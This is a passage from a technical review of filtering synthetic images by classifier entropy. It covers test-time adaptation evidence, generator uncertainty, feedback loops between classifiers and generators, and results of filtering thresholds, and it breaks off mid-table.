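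In an example from *NatADiff* (2025), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a school bus between snowbanks as a snowplow. The gradient for "snowplow", which guidance would follow, was concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks. Guidance towards "snowplow" could therefore produce more snow by the roadside without producing a plow, and the entropy would still fall.

The change may not even be meaningful to a person. *DocVCE* (2025), which works with scanned documents, reports that direct classifier guidance generally yields adversarial examples. High accuracy does not prevent this, because guidance relies on the classifier's gradients, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy. It therefore uses a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, whose gradients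 tend to correspond better to features that people recognise. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that such a classifier's gradients also changed less abruptly from one denoising step to the next.

Guiding generation with a classifier can also improve samples. Triaridis and colleagues guided each image towards whichever class was most probable at each step. This reduced the number of malformed images by 73% to 74% on two collections of simple shapes and by 45% on hands. Guidance towards a class fixed in advance reduced the number by 11% on one collection of shapes and 18% on hands, but slightly increased it on the other collection of shapes.

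Even where guidance helps, entropy from the classifier that guided the sampling is not an independent check on the result, because low entropy partly shows that the guidance worked. The SVHN experiment has this weakness because its sampler and filter use the same scores. A flaw in those scores can steer the sampler toward an image and also let that image pass the filter.

### Evidence from test-time adaptation

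The most thorough tests of entropy as a selection rule come from test-time adaptation, in which a trained classifier adjusts to new, unlabelled images as they arrive, such as photographs taken in fog. The standard method, Tent, changes a small number of parameters to lower the entropy of the predictions. Later methods first discard the images with high entropy, on the assumption that confident predictions are usually right. Researchers can check that assumption because the benchmarks have labels that are hidden from the classifier.

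Selecting samples by entropy works on many kinds of corrupted photographs. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) compared several methods on severely corrupted ImageNet images. A ResNet-50 classified 18.0% of them correctly with no adaptation, 43.1% with Tent, and 47.8% with EATA, which skips uncertain and redundant images. EATA also differs from Tent in other ways, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement over Tent.

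The same paper found the opposite on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. Bird and background usually match in the training images, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Within the group with the worst accuracy, accuracy was lowest on the quarter of images with the lowest entropy. Maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction showed that confident wrong predictions relied more on the background than confident correct ones, which relied mainly on the bird.

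Adapting to such images harmed the model. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst group on Waterbirds and on ColoredMNIST, where the colour of a digit is the misleading cue. EATA and SAR filter by entropy. DeYO, the paper's method, also scrambles each image to destroy the object's shape, and uses the image only if scrambling lowers the probability of the predicted class enough.

| Method | Waterbirds | ColoredMNIST |
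|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.9 | 20.1 |
| Tent (no filter) | 54.1 | 9.8 |
| SAR | 53.4 | 12.4 |
| EATA | 52.4 | 18.0 |
| DeYO | 73.9 | 67.4 |

On Waterbirds, both entropy filters did slightly worse than Tent, which has no filter. On ColoredMNIST, they did better than Tent but still worse than the unadapted classifier. Average accuracy over all Waterbirds images fell only from 83.2% to between 82% and 83% with these three methods, so most of the harm does not show up in that average.

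Adding a second test does not remove all the confident errors. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier was right on only about 60% to 70% of the images that DeYO selects. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, DeYO selected 28% of the images, and the classifier was right on little more than half of those. *POEM* (2025) found that the classifier's accuracy differed between groups of images with entropies in the same range, so entropy does not capture everything that affects reliability.

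Errors can also concentrate in one class. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) ran an ImageNet classifier on photographs with heavy artificial fog. It labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although only 0.2% showed geysers. After the classifier was adapted by entropy minimisation, the share labelled "geyser" rose to 99.3%. An entropy filter would then probably pass nearly every image, even though nearly every prediction was wrong.

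Lowering entropy does not by itself improve accuracy. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026), entropy minimisation reduced average entropy by 0.50 on images the model classified correctly and by 0.44 on those it misclassified. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that a confidence score based on entropy rises under Tent whether or not accuracy does. Entropy might similarly become a less reliable sign of error in a classifier retrained on its own confident samples, but the classifier's real labelled examples would counteract this.

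The test-time adaptation results are only an imperfect analogy for synthetic data. The images are photographs, altered photographs or composites, and adaptation has no intended label to learn from, so a confident mistake directly becomes the training target. With synthetic data, if the generator correctly produces a seven and the classifier confidently predicts "one", the training label is still "seven", so keeping the sample is right and training on it could correct the classifier. We can therefore infer little from test-time adaptation about how much harm confident errors do in synthetic training sets. However, the finding that low-entropy predictions can be wrong, especially when the classifier relies on background, still applies. A generated kitchen scene that should contain a dog but does not could pass an entropy filter if the classifier associates such kitchens with dogs.

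### The generator's own uncertainty

The entropy filter uses the classifier's uncertainty about which class an image shows. This can differ from the generator's uncertainty about its own output, which may be high, for instance, because it was trained on few images of that kind. A misshapen seven may be unmistakable as a seven even though the generator learned little about images like it. A realistic digit halfway between a four and a nine may be easy to generate but hard to classify.

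*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the generator's uncertainty by making small random changes to the last layer of a trained diffusion model that remain plausible given the training data. Five models altered this way each generate an image from the same starting noise. If the images differ greatly in content, as measured by CLIP, the uncertainty is high.

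To test the measure, they generated 12,000 ImageNet images, kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty and compared them with a random 10,000. They report precision as a measure of fidelity and recall as a measure of variety. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region real images occupy in a feature space. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region generated images occupy. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) responds to both fidelity and variety, and lower values are better.

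| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Highest realism score | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

The realism score compares each generated image with a reference set of real ones and doesn't measure uncertainty. It raised precision more than generative uncertainty did, but it also lowered recall more. Jazbec and colleagues attribute their own method's loss of recall to differences between classes, since filtering removes more images from classes with high average uncertainty.

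Two earlier measures of the generator's uncertainty, both based on differences between pixels, gave little or no improvement. One of them, BayesDiff, mostly assigned high uncertainty to images with cluttered backgrounds. Selecting images by the generator's likelihood didn't help either. In a test with a different diffusion model, the most likely images had a worse FID (11.86) than randomly chosen ones (11.31).

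*Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) builds the uncertainty estimate into the generator. Its method, UA-Flow, trains a flow-matching model to predict both the velocity and its likely error, then accumulates the errors along the path to get an uncertainty for each part of the finished image. Lao Beyer and Karaman generated 100,000 images per dataset and discarded the most uncertain 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 50%.

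Discarding more samples raised precision and lowered recall. FID improved on ImageNet at both resolutions tested, 128 and 256 pixels, but worsened on CIFAR-10. The difference probably comes from the quality of the unfiltered samples. On CIFAR-10 the generator already had an FID of about 2, so the loss of variety outweighed the small gain in fidelity. On ImageNet, without guidance, the unfiltered FID was above 20. A filter of this kind seems most useful when the generator is poor.

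The link between uncertainty and quality was also modest for single images. The rank correlation between UA-Flow's uncertainty and an image's distance from real data was 0.24 on CIFAR-10, 0.37 on ImageNet at 128 pixels and 0.44 at 256, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Lao Beyer and Karaman compared small patches of the images, one of the earlier pixel-based measures had negative correlations, as low as −0.57 on CIFAR-10, so a filter based on it would tend to keep the worse patches.

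Triaridis and colleagues report weaker results for variance filtering, an earlier generator-side method. Discarding the 10% of samples with the highest variance removed 12% and 18% of the malformed images from the two shape datasets, and 9% from the hands dataset. If they counted malformed images among the samples that remained, discarding 10% at random would have removed about 10% of the malformed images. By that standard, the method clearly beat chance on only one of the three datasets and did slightly worse than chance on hands.

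These experiments measured image quality and variety but did not train a classifier on the filtered images. A generator's uncertainty may also be low for a mislabelled image, such as a photorealistic butterfly produced for the prompt "papillon". Precision compares generated images with real ones of every class, so it would not detect this mistake if the reference images include butterflies.

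## How bad samples lower accuracy, and when the harm feeds back

A bad sample that gets past a filter matters only if training on it makes the classifier worse. A wrong label does this directly by reversing the training signal. Low fidelity does it indirectly, by training the classifier on images unlike those it will classify, and sometimes causes no measurable damage.

### How a wrong label moves the boundary

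Suppose a classifier gives a clear image of a one a probability of 0.95 for "one" and 0.05 for "seven". If the label is "one", the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores (predicted probability minus label) are −0.05 and 0.05, so the training step changes little. If the label is "seven", they are 0.95 and −0.95, so the step pushes both scores in the wrong direction, nineteen times as strongly. Because the classifier computes its scores from features that many images share, the same step also shifts its scores toward "seven" for real images of ones with a similar upright stroke.

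It takes nineteen correctly labelled images of a one to cancel that mislabelled one. If 5% of the images of ones are labelled "seven", the effects of the correct and incorrect labels balance when the classifier gives "one" a probability of 0.95, and it settles there. It still classifies every clear one correctly, but makes errors on ambiguous digits.

Suppose a fraction η of a group of similar-looking digits are ones and the rest are sevens. With correct labels, a well-trained classifier predicts "one" when η is above 0.5. But if all the training data come from a generator that labels a fifth of its ones "seven" and never makes the opposite mistake, the share of the group labelled "one" falls to 0.8η. The classifier then predicts "one" only when η is above 0.625, so it misclassifies groups with η between 0.5 and 0.625 as sevens, although most of their digits are ones.

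If the generator made both mistakes equally often, the share labelled "one" would be 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η). This is one half exactly when η is one half, so the boundary would stay in place. Systematic errors like the papillon butterflies are therefore worse than random ones at the same rate. This calculation assumes plenty of data. With few images, random errors can also lower accuracy, because a large network can memorise individual wrong labels and apply them to similar images.

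### What low fidelity costs

Training on a blurry synthetic image of a ship labelled "ship" correctly raises the classifier's score for "ship", but it ties that score to whatever features the image has. Some of these features, such as the outline of a hull, also occur in real photographs, so what the classifier learns from them carries over. Others are artefacts of the generator. When half the training images are synthetic, half of the training signal may go into features that are useless on real photographs.

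Kua and Song derive an upper limit on this loss of accuracy. They measure the difference between real and generated data by the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Any classifier's error rates on real and generated data differ by at most d.

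If a training set has α synthetic images for every real one, the synthetic share is α/(1 + α), so the error rate on the mixture differs from the error rate on real data by at most αd/(1 + α). This difference can mislead the choice of classifier in two ways. The classifier that is best on the mixture may do worse on real data by that amount, and the classifier that is best on real data may look worse on the mixture by the same amount. Adding the two gives

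extra error on real data ≤ 2αd / (1 + α)

With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the limit is d. Both distributions are over pairs of images and labels, so blur and wrong labels both count towards d. If a generator made perfect images but gave a tenth of them impossible labels, d would be 0.1.

This limit compares the best possible classifiers. For a classifier trained on n real images and αn synthetic ones, the full bound also has a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√((1 + α)n), which reflects the benefit of a larger training set. Other terms depend on the training error, how much the classifier changes when one training image changes, and how closely the generator depends on its own training data. Kua and Song did not estimate the last two.

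The bound is too loose to predict whether synthetic data will help. On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 real training images, the benefit it assigns to extra data is at most about 0.005, ignoring constants. The estimated distance from the real data was at least 0.03 even for the closest generator, so the penalty for distance appears to be several times larger than the benefit. Yet two of the four classifiers gained more than 3.5 percentage points from that generator's images. The bound does give a reason to expect less help from generators that are further from the real data.

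### When generated images help and when they hurt

Kua and Song tested that expectation on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and two medical collections, DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST. They trained a VAE, two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE), and a flow-matching model on each dataset, then added the generated images to the training sets of four classifiers. None of the generators or classifiers had seen any other data. This avoids a problem with text-to-image systems pretrained on billions of pictures, which can pass on information from those pictures and make it hard to tell what the synthetic images themselves contribute.

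The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with one synthetic image for every real one. The fourth column covers the two diffusion models and flow matching. The last column gives the accuracy when the synthetic images are replaced with an equal number of cropped, flipped or otherwise altered real images.

| Dataset and classifier | Real images only | With VAE images | With images from the other three | With altered real images |
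|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 94.3–94.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 87.7 | 87.6 | 90.3–90.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.7–89.1 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 86.3–86.9 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 74.9–75.9 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 58.7 | 59.0 | 62.4–63.1 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 58.7 | 58.6 | 63.0–64.5 | 61.4 |
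| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 47.3–51.4 | 46.6 |

The three better generators helped every classifier except ResNet-18, which was already the most accurate and had the least to gain. The VAE, whose images were much blurrier, helped almost none of them. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CIFAR-100, but changed the accuracy of the other three classifiers by at most 0.6 points.

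That near-zero effect is surprising given how bad the VAE's images were. Kua and Song estimated a lower bound on d by taking the largest gap between any classifier's error on real test images and its error on newly generated ones. For the VAE on CIFAR-10, the gap was 77 percentage points, so at least one classifier recognized the requested class in fewer than a quarter of the VAE's images. Random guessing would have been right a tenth of the time.

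Extra training may have hidden some of the harm. Each classifier went through its training set a fixed number of times, so doubling the set also doubled the number of training steps. Adding altered real images increased the steps by the same amount, and on CIFAR-10 the classifiers were 1.7 to 3.2 points less accurate with VAE images than with altered real images. The second premise therefore holds for all four classifiers when VAE images are compared with ordinary augmentation, but holds clearly for only one when they are compared with no augmentation.

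The extra training steps also make the largest gains harder to interpret. With eight synthetic images per real one, ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.9% to 66.4%, but the model had trained for nine times as many steps. Ordinary augmentation can produce most of such a gain in the same number of steps, so the generators contributed much less than 24.5 points.

The MNIST results help separate the effect of blur from that of wrong labels. The VAE had the worst FID, 20.9 against 5.0 for DDPM. Yet when ResNet-18 was trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic digits, its accuracy rose 0.06 points with the VAE's digits and fell 0.33 with DDPM's. The largest gap between a classifier's error on synthetic digits and its error on real ones was 3 points for the VAE and 13 for DDPM. Since the classifiers got only about 1% of real digits wrong, at least one of them must have disagreed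 with the intended label on about one in seven of DDPM's digits. Plausibly, the VAE's digits were blurry but correctly labelled, while more of DDPM's were sharp but wrongly labelled. Kua and Song did not have people check the labels, and the accuracy differences are small, but the result is a reason not to rely on FID alone to judge whether samples will do harm.

On DermaMNIST, adding DDPM's images lowered the accuracy of every classifier. With eight DDPM images per real image, ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.3%. The same number of VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.4% to 82.8%. These results are harder to interpret because 67% of the real images belong to one class, while the synthetic images were spread evenly over all seven. Adding them changed how common each class was in training but not in the test set.

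The effect also depended on the amount of real data, and samples that would lower a well-trained classifier's accuracy can help one that is short of data. With a fifth of CIFAR-100, or 90 images per class, VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%, even though the generator was trained on only those same images. With all the real data, VP-SDE images lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points.

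These results also limit what we can infer from experiments with weak generators. ResNet-18 lost 4 points on CIFAR-100 when the classifier had no influence on the generator. Pooladzandi and colleagues observed a similar drop of 3.9 points on SVHN. This supports the simpler explanation that bad samples caused the SVHN drop without a feedback loop.

### What counts as a feedback loop

A feedback loop requires influence in both directions, repeated over rounds:

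classifier in round t → synthetic data in round t + 1 → classifier in round t + 1

The harm feeds back only if a worse classifier makes the next batch of synthetic data worse than it would otherwise have been, and that data in turn makes the next classifier worse. The loop gain g is the average number of extra errors in the next round caused by each extra error in the current one. If 10 extra errors per thousand test images in one round cause 3 extra errors per thousand in the next, g is 0.3.

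An experimenter could measure g by running two identical copies of a system, damaging the classifier in one for a single round, and comparing the copies afterwards on real test images. Observing that accuracy declines over time isn't enough to measure g, because several other processes cause the same decline.

| Process | What each round passes to the next | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss | Nothing new, since the synthetic set is fixed | A generator, used once |
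| Self-training | Labels predicted by the classifier | Real unlabelled data |
| Model collapse | Generated samples, which train the next generator | The previous generator |
| Classifier–generator loop | Samples that the classifier shaped or selected | A generator under the classifier's influence |

Model collapse is the easiest of these to confuse with the loop. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, describe it as a process in which generators train on the output of earlier generators, so the data lose their rare cases and eventually shrink towards a single typical example. This can happen without a classifier. A classifier trained on such data will get worse, but replacing it with a perfect one would not improve the next generator's samples, whereas in a classifier–generator loop it would.

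### How a classifier can influence a generator

The most direct route is shared parameters, as in the SVHN model.

Classifier guidance is a second route, and it does not change the generator's parameters. It follows the gradient of log p(y | x), where y is the requested class and x is the unfinished image. With respect to the class scores, this gradient is the label minus the predicted probabilities, which is the gradient of the training loss with its sign reversed. It therefore approaches zero as the classifier becomes certain of y.

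Li, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation*, found that classifier guidance stops before an image has the fine texture of its class, because a half-finished image with the right outline and colours is already easy to classify. They multiplied the guidance by the maximum possible entropy divided by the current entropy of the classifier's prediction, which strengthens the guidance as the classifier grows more confident. They also trained the classifier to be less certain about noisy images. On ImageNet, these changes improved FID from 12.0 to 6.78 for a diffusion model that relied entirely on the classifier for class information, and from 4.59 to 4.09 for a model that also took the class as an input.

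This is good evidence for the first step of the loop, since changing the classifier's confidence changed the quality of the samples. It is also evidence against the entropy filter, because the classifier was confident about the unfinished images. Li and colleagues did not train the classifier on the resulting images, so the experiment covers only half of the loop.

A third route is through pseudo-labels, which a generator can use to learn what each class looks like. If the classifier labels some wolves as huskies, the generator will learn to produce some wolves for the husky class.

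The fourth is selection, in which the generator stays unchanged and the classifier determines which of the generator's samples enter the training set. This limits the damage in one respect, because selection can change how common each kind of sample is but cannot create bad ones. A classifier that misclassifies pictures of empty kitchens as dogs can let them in, but only as many as the generator makes.

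### A toy model of the loop

A simple recurrence, meant purely as an illustration, shows why harm does not have to mean runaway decline:

error(t + 1) = 0.08 + g · error(t)

0.08 is the error rate the classifier would have without feedback, and g is the loop gain. If the error settles, it settles at 0.08 / (1 − g), where both sides are equal.

With g = 0.33, an error that starts at 0.080 rises to 0.106, 0.115 and 0.118, approaching a limit of 0.119. The limit is 0.16 with g = 0.5 and 0.8 with g = 0.9. At g = 1 the error rises by 0.08 every round, and above 1 it rises by more each round. In both cases the formula lets the error grow without limit, but a real classifier would stop getting worse at about the level of guessing.

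The limit for g = 0.33 is close to the 11.9% error of the unfiltered SVHN run, so a modest feedback loop could explain that result as well as a one-off loss could. A one-off loss would raise the error once and leave it there, while in the loop each increase would be about a third of the one before. Measuring the error over three or four rounds would distinguish them, and the ratio between successive increases would estimate g.

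The same formula also describes improvement. With g = 0.33, a classifier that starts with an error of 0.40 goes to 0.212, then 0.150, and approaches 0.119. Whether repeated rounds help or hurt depends on the classifier's starting error as well as the gain.

Real loops may not have a constant gain. Suppose a classifier passes on a larger share of its errors when its error rate is higher, so that error(t + 1) = 0.08 + 2 · error(t)². An error that starts below 0.40 then settles at 0.10, while one that starts above 0.40 keeps growing. Such a system would look safe in tests that began with a good classifier but could fail when labels were scarce.

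### Loops that researchers have measured

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that are retrained on data partly labelled by earlier versions of themselves, as when people post photographs with automatic tags and a developer later collects them for training. In each round, m new examples get labels from people and k get labels from the current model. They tracked a bias, such as the share of images a model labels "dog", and proved that it can never drift from its true value by more than

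δ (m + k) / m

Here δ is the largest possible difference, in that bias, between a newly trained model's predictions and its training data. If g = k / (m + k) is the share of the new data that the model labels, the bound becomes δ / (1 − g), the same form as the limit of the toy model. When the model labels 80% of the new examples, its initial bias can grow at most fivefold, and when it labels 50%, at most twofold. As long as people keep supplying some fixed share of the labels and δ stays small, the bias cannot grow without limit.

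A model keeps δ small if its predictions reproduce the mixture of labels in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one-third show doctors. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will call all of them nurses, and the next training set will have too many pictures labeled "nurse". A classifier that labels a random two-thirds of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor" will make more mistakes on individual pictures but leave the proportions unchanged.

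In an image-classification test by Taori and Hashimoto, half of the pictures showed dogs. The training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the growing dataset helped more than the wrong labels hurt. The bias toward "dog" grew more when they held the size of the training set constant.

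The result was different for imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things. About 70% of the labels for the activities studied were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, before any feedback. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when 50% did. Most of the distortion therefore came from the initial training, and feedback added 5 to 7 points. The bound was useless here because it was five times the initial error of 20 points, or 100 points.

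They also retrained a small language model on its own continuations of sentences. When the model chose the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks per continuation rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, exceeding the bound. When it sampled at random among likely words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee assumes that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round and that only the labels change. That is reasonable for photographs taken by people, but it fails when a generator's images depend on the classifier, so the bound is little help in estimating how much harm a classifier–generator loop could do.

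Wyllie and colleagues examined what happens when the inputs change as well as the labels. Their first experiment kept one generator fixed and trained a chain of classifiers on its images, each using labels predicted by the classifier before it. On coloured versions of MNIST and SVHN, where the task was to tell digits below five from the rest, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On FairFace, a dataset of face images, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations. As in self-training, the loop ran through the labels, but the images were synthetic.

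In the second experiment, each generator also trained on the output of the previous one. The images became useless for training a classifier after about 15 generations on coloured MNIST digits, 5 on SVHN digits, and between 1 and 5 on faces. In the runs that used only synthetic data, the classifiers had no influence on the generators, so the decline in the images was model collapse. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline.

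The classifiers' own feedback helped accuracy in this setting. Wyllie and colleagues also labelled every generation's images with a single classifier trained on the original data. On both digit datasets, classifiers trained on those labels ended up 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than classifiers in the chain. The original classifier could not reliably label the increasingly distorted images, whereas each classifier in the chain had learned from images only slightly different from the ones it had to label. But the chained classifiers were considerably less fair, in that their error rates differed more between groups.

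When they scored each classifier against labels from its predecessor, accuracy appeared to stay at almost 100%. The decline was visible only on real images with independent labels, so a developer who tests on data from inside the loop may not notice it.

In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested a setup closer to the loop that Pooladzandi and colleagues described. They retrained the generator for up to ten generations on a mixture of real and generated images, each time using the previous classifier and CLIP to screen out uncertain samples. On coloured MNIST digits, most classifiers improved over the generations. On CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, several got worse, and LeNet, the smallest, lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate overall but declined faster.

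If the third premise held, the samples should have deteriorated along with the classifiers, but by FID they did not. On the CIFAR images, FID went from 249.3 in the first generation to 210.6 in the third and 223.0 in the tenth, so the images were very poor throughout but slightly better at the end. FID does not measure whether labels are correct, so wrong labels may have become more common without affecting it. The classifiers may instead have deteriorated because the share of synthetic data rose, since the training set began with none and kept the output of the last three generations. The experiment shows that repeated augmentation can hurt accuracy, but it does not show that the classifier's errors were responsible.

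Zhang and colleagues suggest a formula in which bias in each generation equals the previous bias times an amplification factor. The factor rises with the bias already in the dataset and with poor or unbalanced generation, and it falls with the classifier's ability to resist bias. As with the loop gain, bias grows when the factor is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. They call the formula a conjecture and did not estimate its constants. It has no counterpart to the 0.08 in the toy model, so a constant factor below 1 would eventually remove all bias, which seems too optimistic.

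Generative replay would be a good place to look for stronger evidence. A model learns a series of tasks and trains on generated samples of the earlier ones so as not to forget them, often with labels from its own previous version. By the tenth task, samples of the first have gone through nine rounds of copying. If each round mislabelled 5% of the samples that still had correct labels, and nothing corrected the mistakes, 63% of the labels would be right after nine rounds. A classifier that averages out random mistakes would be more accurate than its labels, but averaging would not remove systematic mistakes.

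*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) extends the question to language models, trained repeatedly on synthetic text modelled on a dataset of biographies. Disparities between demographic groups widened even as perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved. The effect was strongest when models trained on their own output. As with the imSitu photographs, a measure of average performance would not have shown the change.

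### A loop that helps both models

The mutual improvement reported in *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (2023) came from dual pseudo training. First, a semi-supervised classifier learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, then assigns a pseudo-label to every image. Next, a diffusion model trains on all the real images, using the pseudo-labels as its class input. Finally, the classifier trains again with generated images added, 128 per class in the best setting.

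On ImageNet, with one label for each of the 1,000 classes, the classifier was right on 52.9% of test images, so close to half of its pseudo-labels were probably wrong. With the generated images added, its accuracy rose to 58.6%. With two labels per class, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 69.5%, and with five, from 72.4% to 74.4%. A larger classifier with about twelve labels per class gained 0.8 points. The benefit shrank as the classifier improved, much as in Kua and Song's results.

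The generator's results give an idea of how strongly a classifier's errors affect samples through this route. The table shows results for the smaller of two diffusion models at 256-pixel resolution. Lower FID and higher Inception Scores are better.

| Real labels per class | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.99 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 4.34 | 163.0 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 199.7 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 217.5 |
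| All | 3.31 | 221.6 |

Better pseudo-labels produced better samples, as the third premise requires, but the effect on fidelity was small. Even when the classifier supplying the pseudo-labels was wrong almost half the time, the generator's FID was close to that of one trained with every label. The Inception Score worsened more, which fits the idea that wrong pseudo-labels mainly make the classes less distinct and leave the images realistic.

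The likely reason is that the generator learned what images look like from more than a million real photographs, and the classifier supplied only the labels. In the fully synthetic chains of Wyllie and colleagues, each new generator learned only from the previous one's output. The SVHN model is in between, since it kept training on real photographs but used the same network to classify and to generate.

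The paper also reports another improvement after a further round, in which the improved classifier relabelled the images and the generator trained again. This short loop was beneficial, but one extra round cannot show where the process would settle. All of these gains came without an entropy filter. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests using CLIP to remove generated images that do not match their labels and withholding low-confidence pseudo-labels from the generator.

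## Setting the threshold, and what filters have achieved

The fourth premise is that discarding uncertain samples stops the damage. If so, a classifier trained on the samples that pass a single round of filtering should be more accurate than one trained on all of them. On SVHN, it was more accurate by 5.4 points. In other studies, a filter that checks both the entropy and the intended label brought gains of 3 to 10 points, but two well-controlled tests of filters based on other measures found almost no benefit.

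### Checking the label as well as the entropy

An entropy filter can keep clear but mislabelled images, such as butterflies labelled "papillon", a dog breed. The obvious fix is to also require the predicted class to match the intended label.

Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the two requirements together in *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning*. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, help train a shared model without handing over their data. In the one-shot version, each client contacts the server only once. In their method, each client sends an average of its images' CLIP features, which summarises the images' visual style. The server gives this summary to Stable Diffusion along with a prompt naming a class, then trains a ResNet-18 on the generated images alone.

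CLIP compares each generated image with one text per class, which yields a probability for every class. An image passes if the top class is the intended label and the normalized entropy is at most 0.3. Normalized entropy is H / ln C, where H is the entropy of the class probabilities and C is the number of classes, so it lies between 0 and 1. The server replaces rejected images with new ones, so filtering does not shrink the training set.

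The table shows test accuracy in percent on three collections of images in several styles, such as photographs, sketches and clip art. Adaptive guidance, the other component tested, gives a client's summary more influence when that client's images resemble one another.

| Components used | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.7 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| Adaptive guidance | 58.8 | 57.0 | 54.2 |
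| Filter | 63.6 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Both | 68.8 | 60.3 | 58.1 |

The filter raised accuracy by 3.3 to 9.9 points, depending on the dataset and on whether adaptive guidance was used. Repeated runs of the full method had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the fourth premise holds for a single round, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from entropy, because no run used the label check alone.

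A test of different thresholds on DomainNet gives a hint. The middle column is estimated from the number of replacement images the server had to generate.

| Entropy threshold | Share of images kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 54.2 |
| 0.6 | 53% | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 56.9 |
| 0.4 | 49% | 57.2 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58.4 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 56.6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 let in few extra images, so most of the images still rejected probably had the wrong predicted class. At 0.6, accuracy was 2.2 points above the unfiltered result. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 or 0.3 added another 1.7 to 1.9 points. The label check may therefore account for around half of the gain, although the comparison covers one dataset and has no error bars. The strictest threshold lost most of the entropy check's gain.

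Improving the generator helped about as much as filtering its output. When Tong and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the larger SDXL and kept the filter, accuracy on DomainNet rose from 58.1% to 61.8%.

A single threshold on the probability of the intended label can check both the label and the classifier's certainty. In *Confidence-Guided Diffusion Augmentation for Enhanced Bangla Compound Character Recognition*, Al Rayhan (2026) kept a generated image of a handwritten character only if a classifier with 171 classes gave the intended character a probability of at least 0.90. Any image that passes has the intended label as its top class, and the entropy of the classifier's prediction is at most 0.84 nats. The rule is equivalent to discarding every image on which the scoring classifier's cross-entropy loss exceeds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

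Four classifiers scored between 0.9 and 2.6 points higher after retraining on real and filtered synthetic characters than after training on real characters alone. The best classifier rose from 88.2% to 89.2%. Al Rayhan did not train any classifier on the unfiltered images, so the gains may have come from the generator alone. The filter improved FID only slightly, from 24.6 to between 24.0 and 24.4.

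### A fixed cut-off or a fixed share

A filter can discard every sample above a fixed entropy, or rank the samples and keep a fixed share, such as the 10% with the lowest entropy.

A fixed cut-off has the advantage of responding to quality. It removes few samples from a good generator and many from a bad one. However, the same number can be lenient for one classifier and harsh for another. In the Bangla experiment, four classifiers applied the same 0.90 rule to the same 57,285 images:

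| Scoring classifier | Accuracy on real characters | Share of images kept |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 88.2% | 83% |
| DenseNet121 | 78.8% | 59% |
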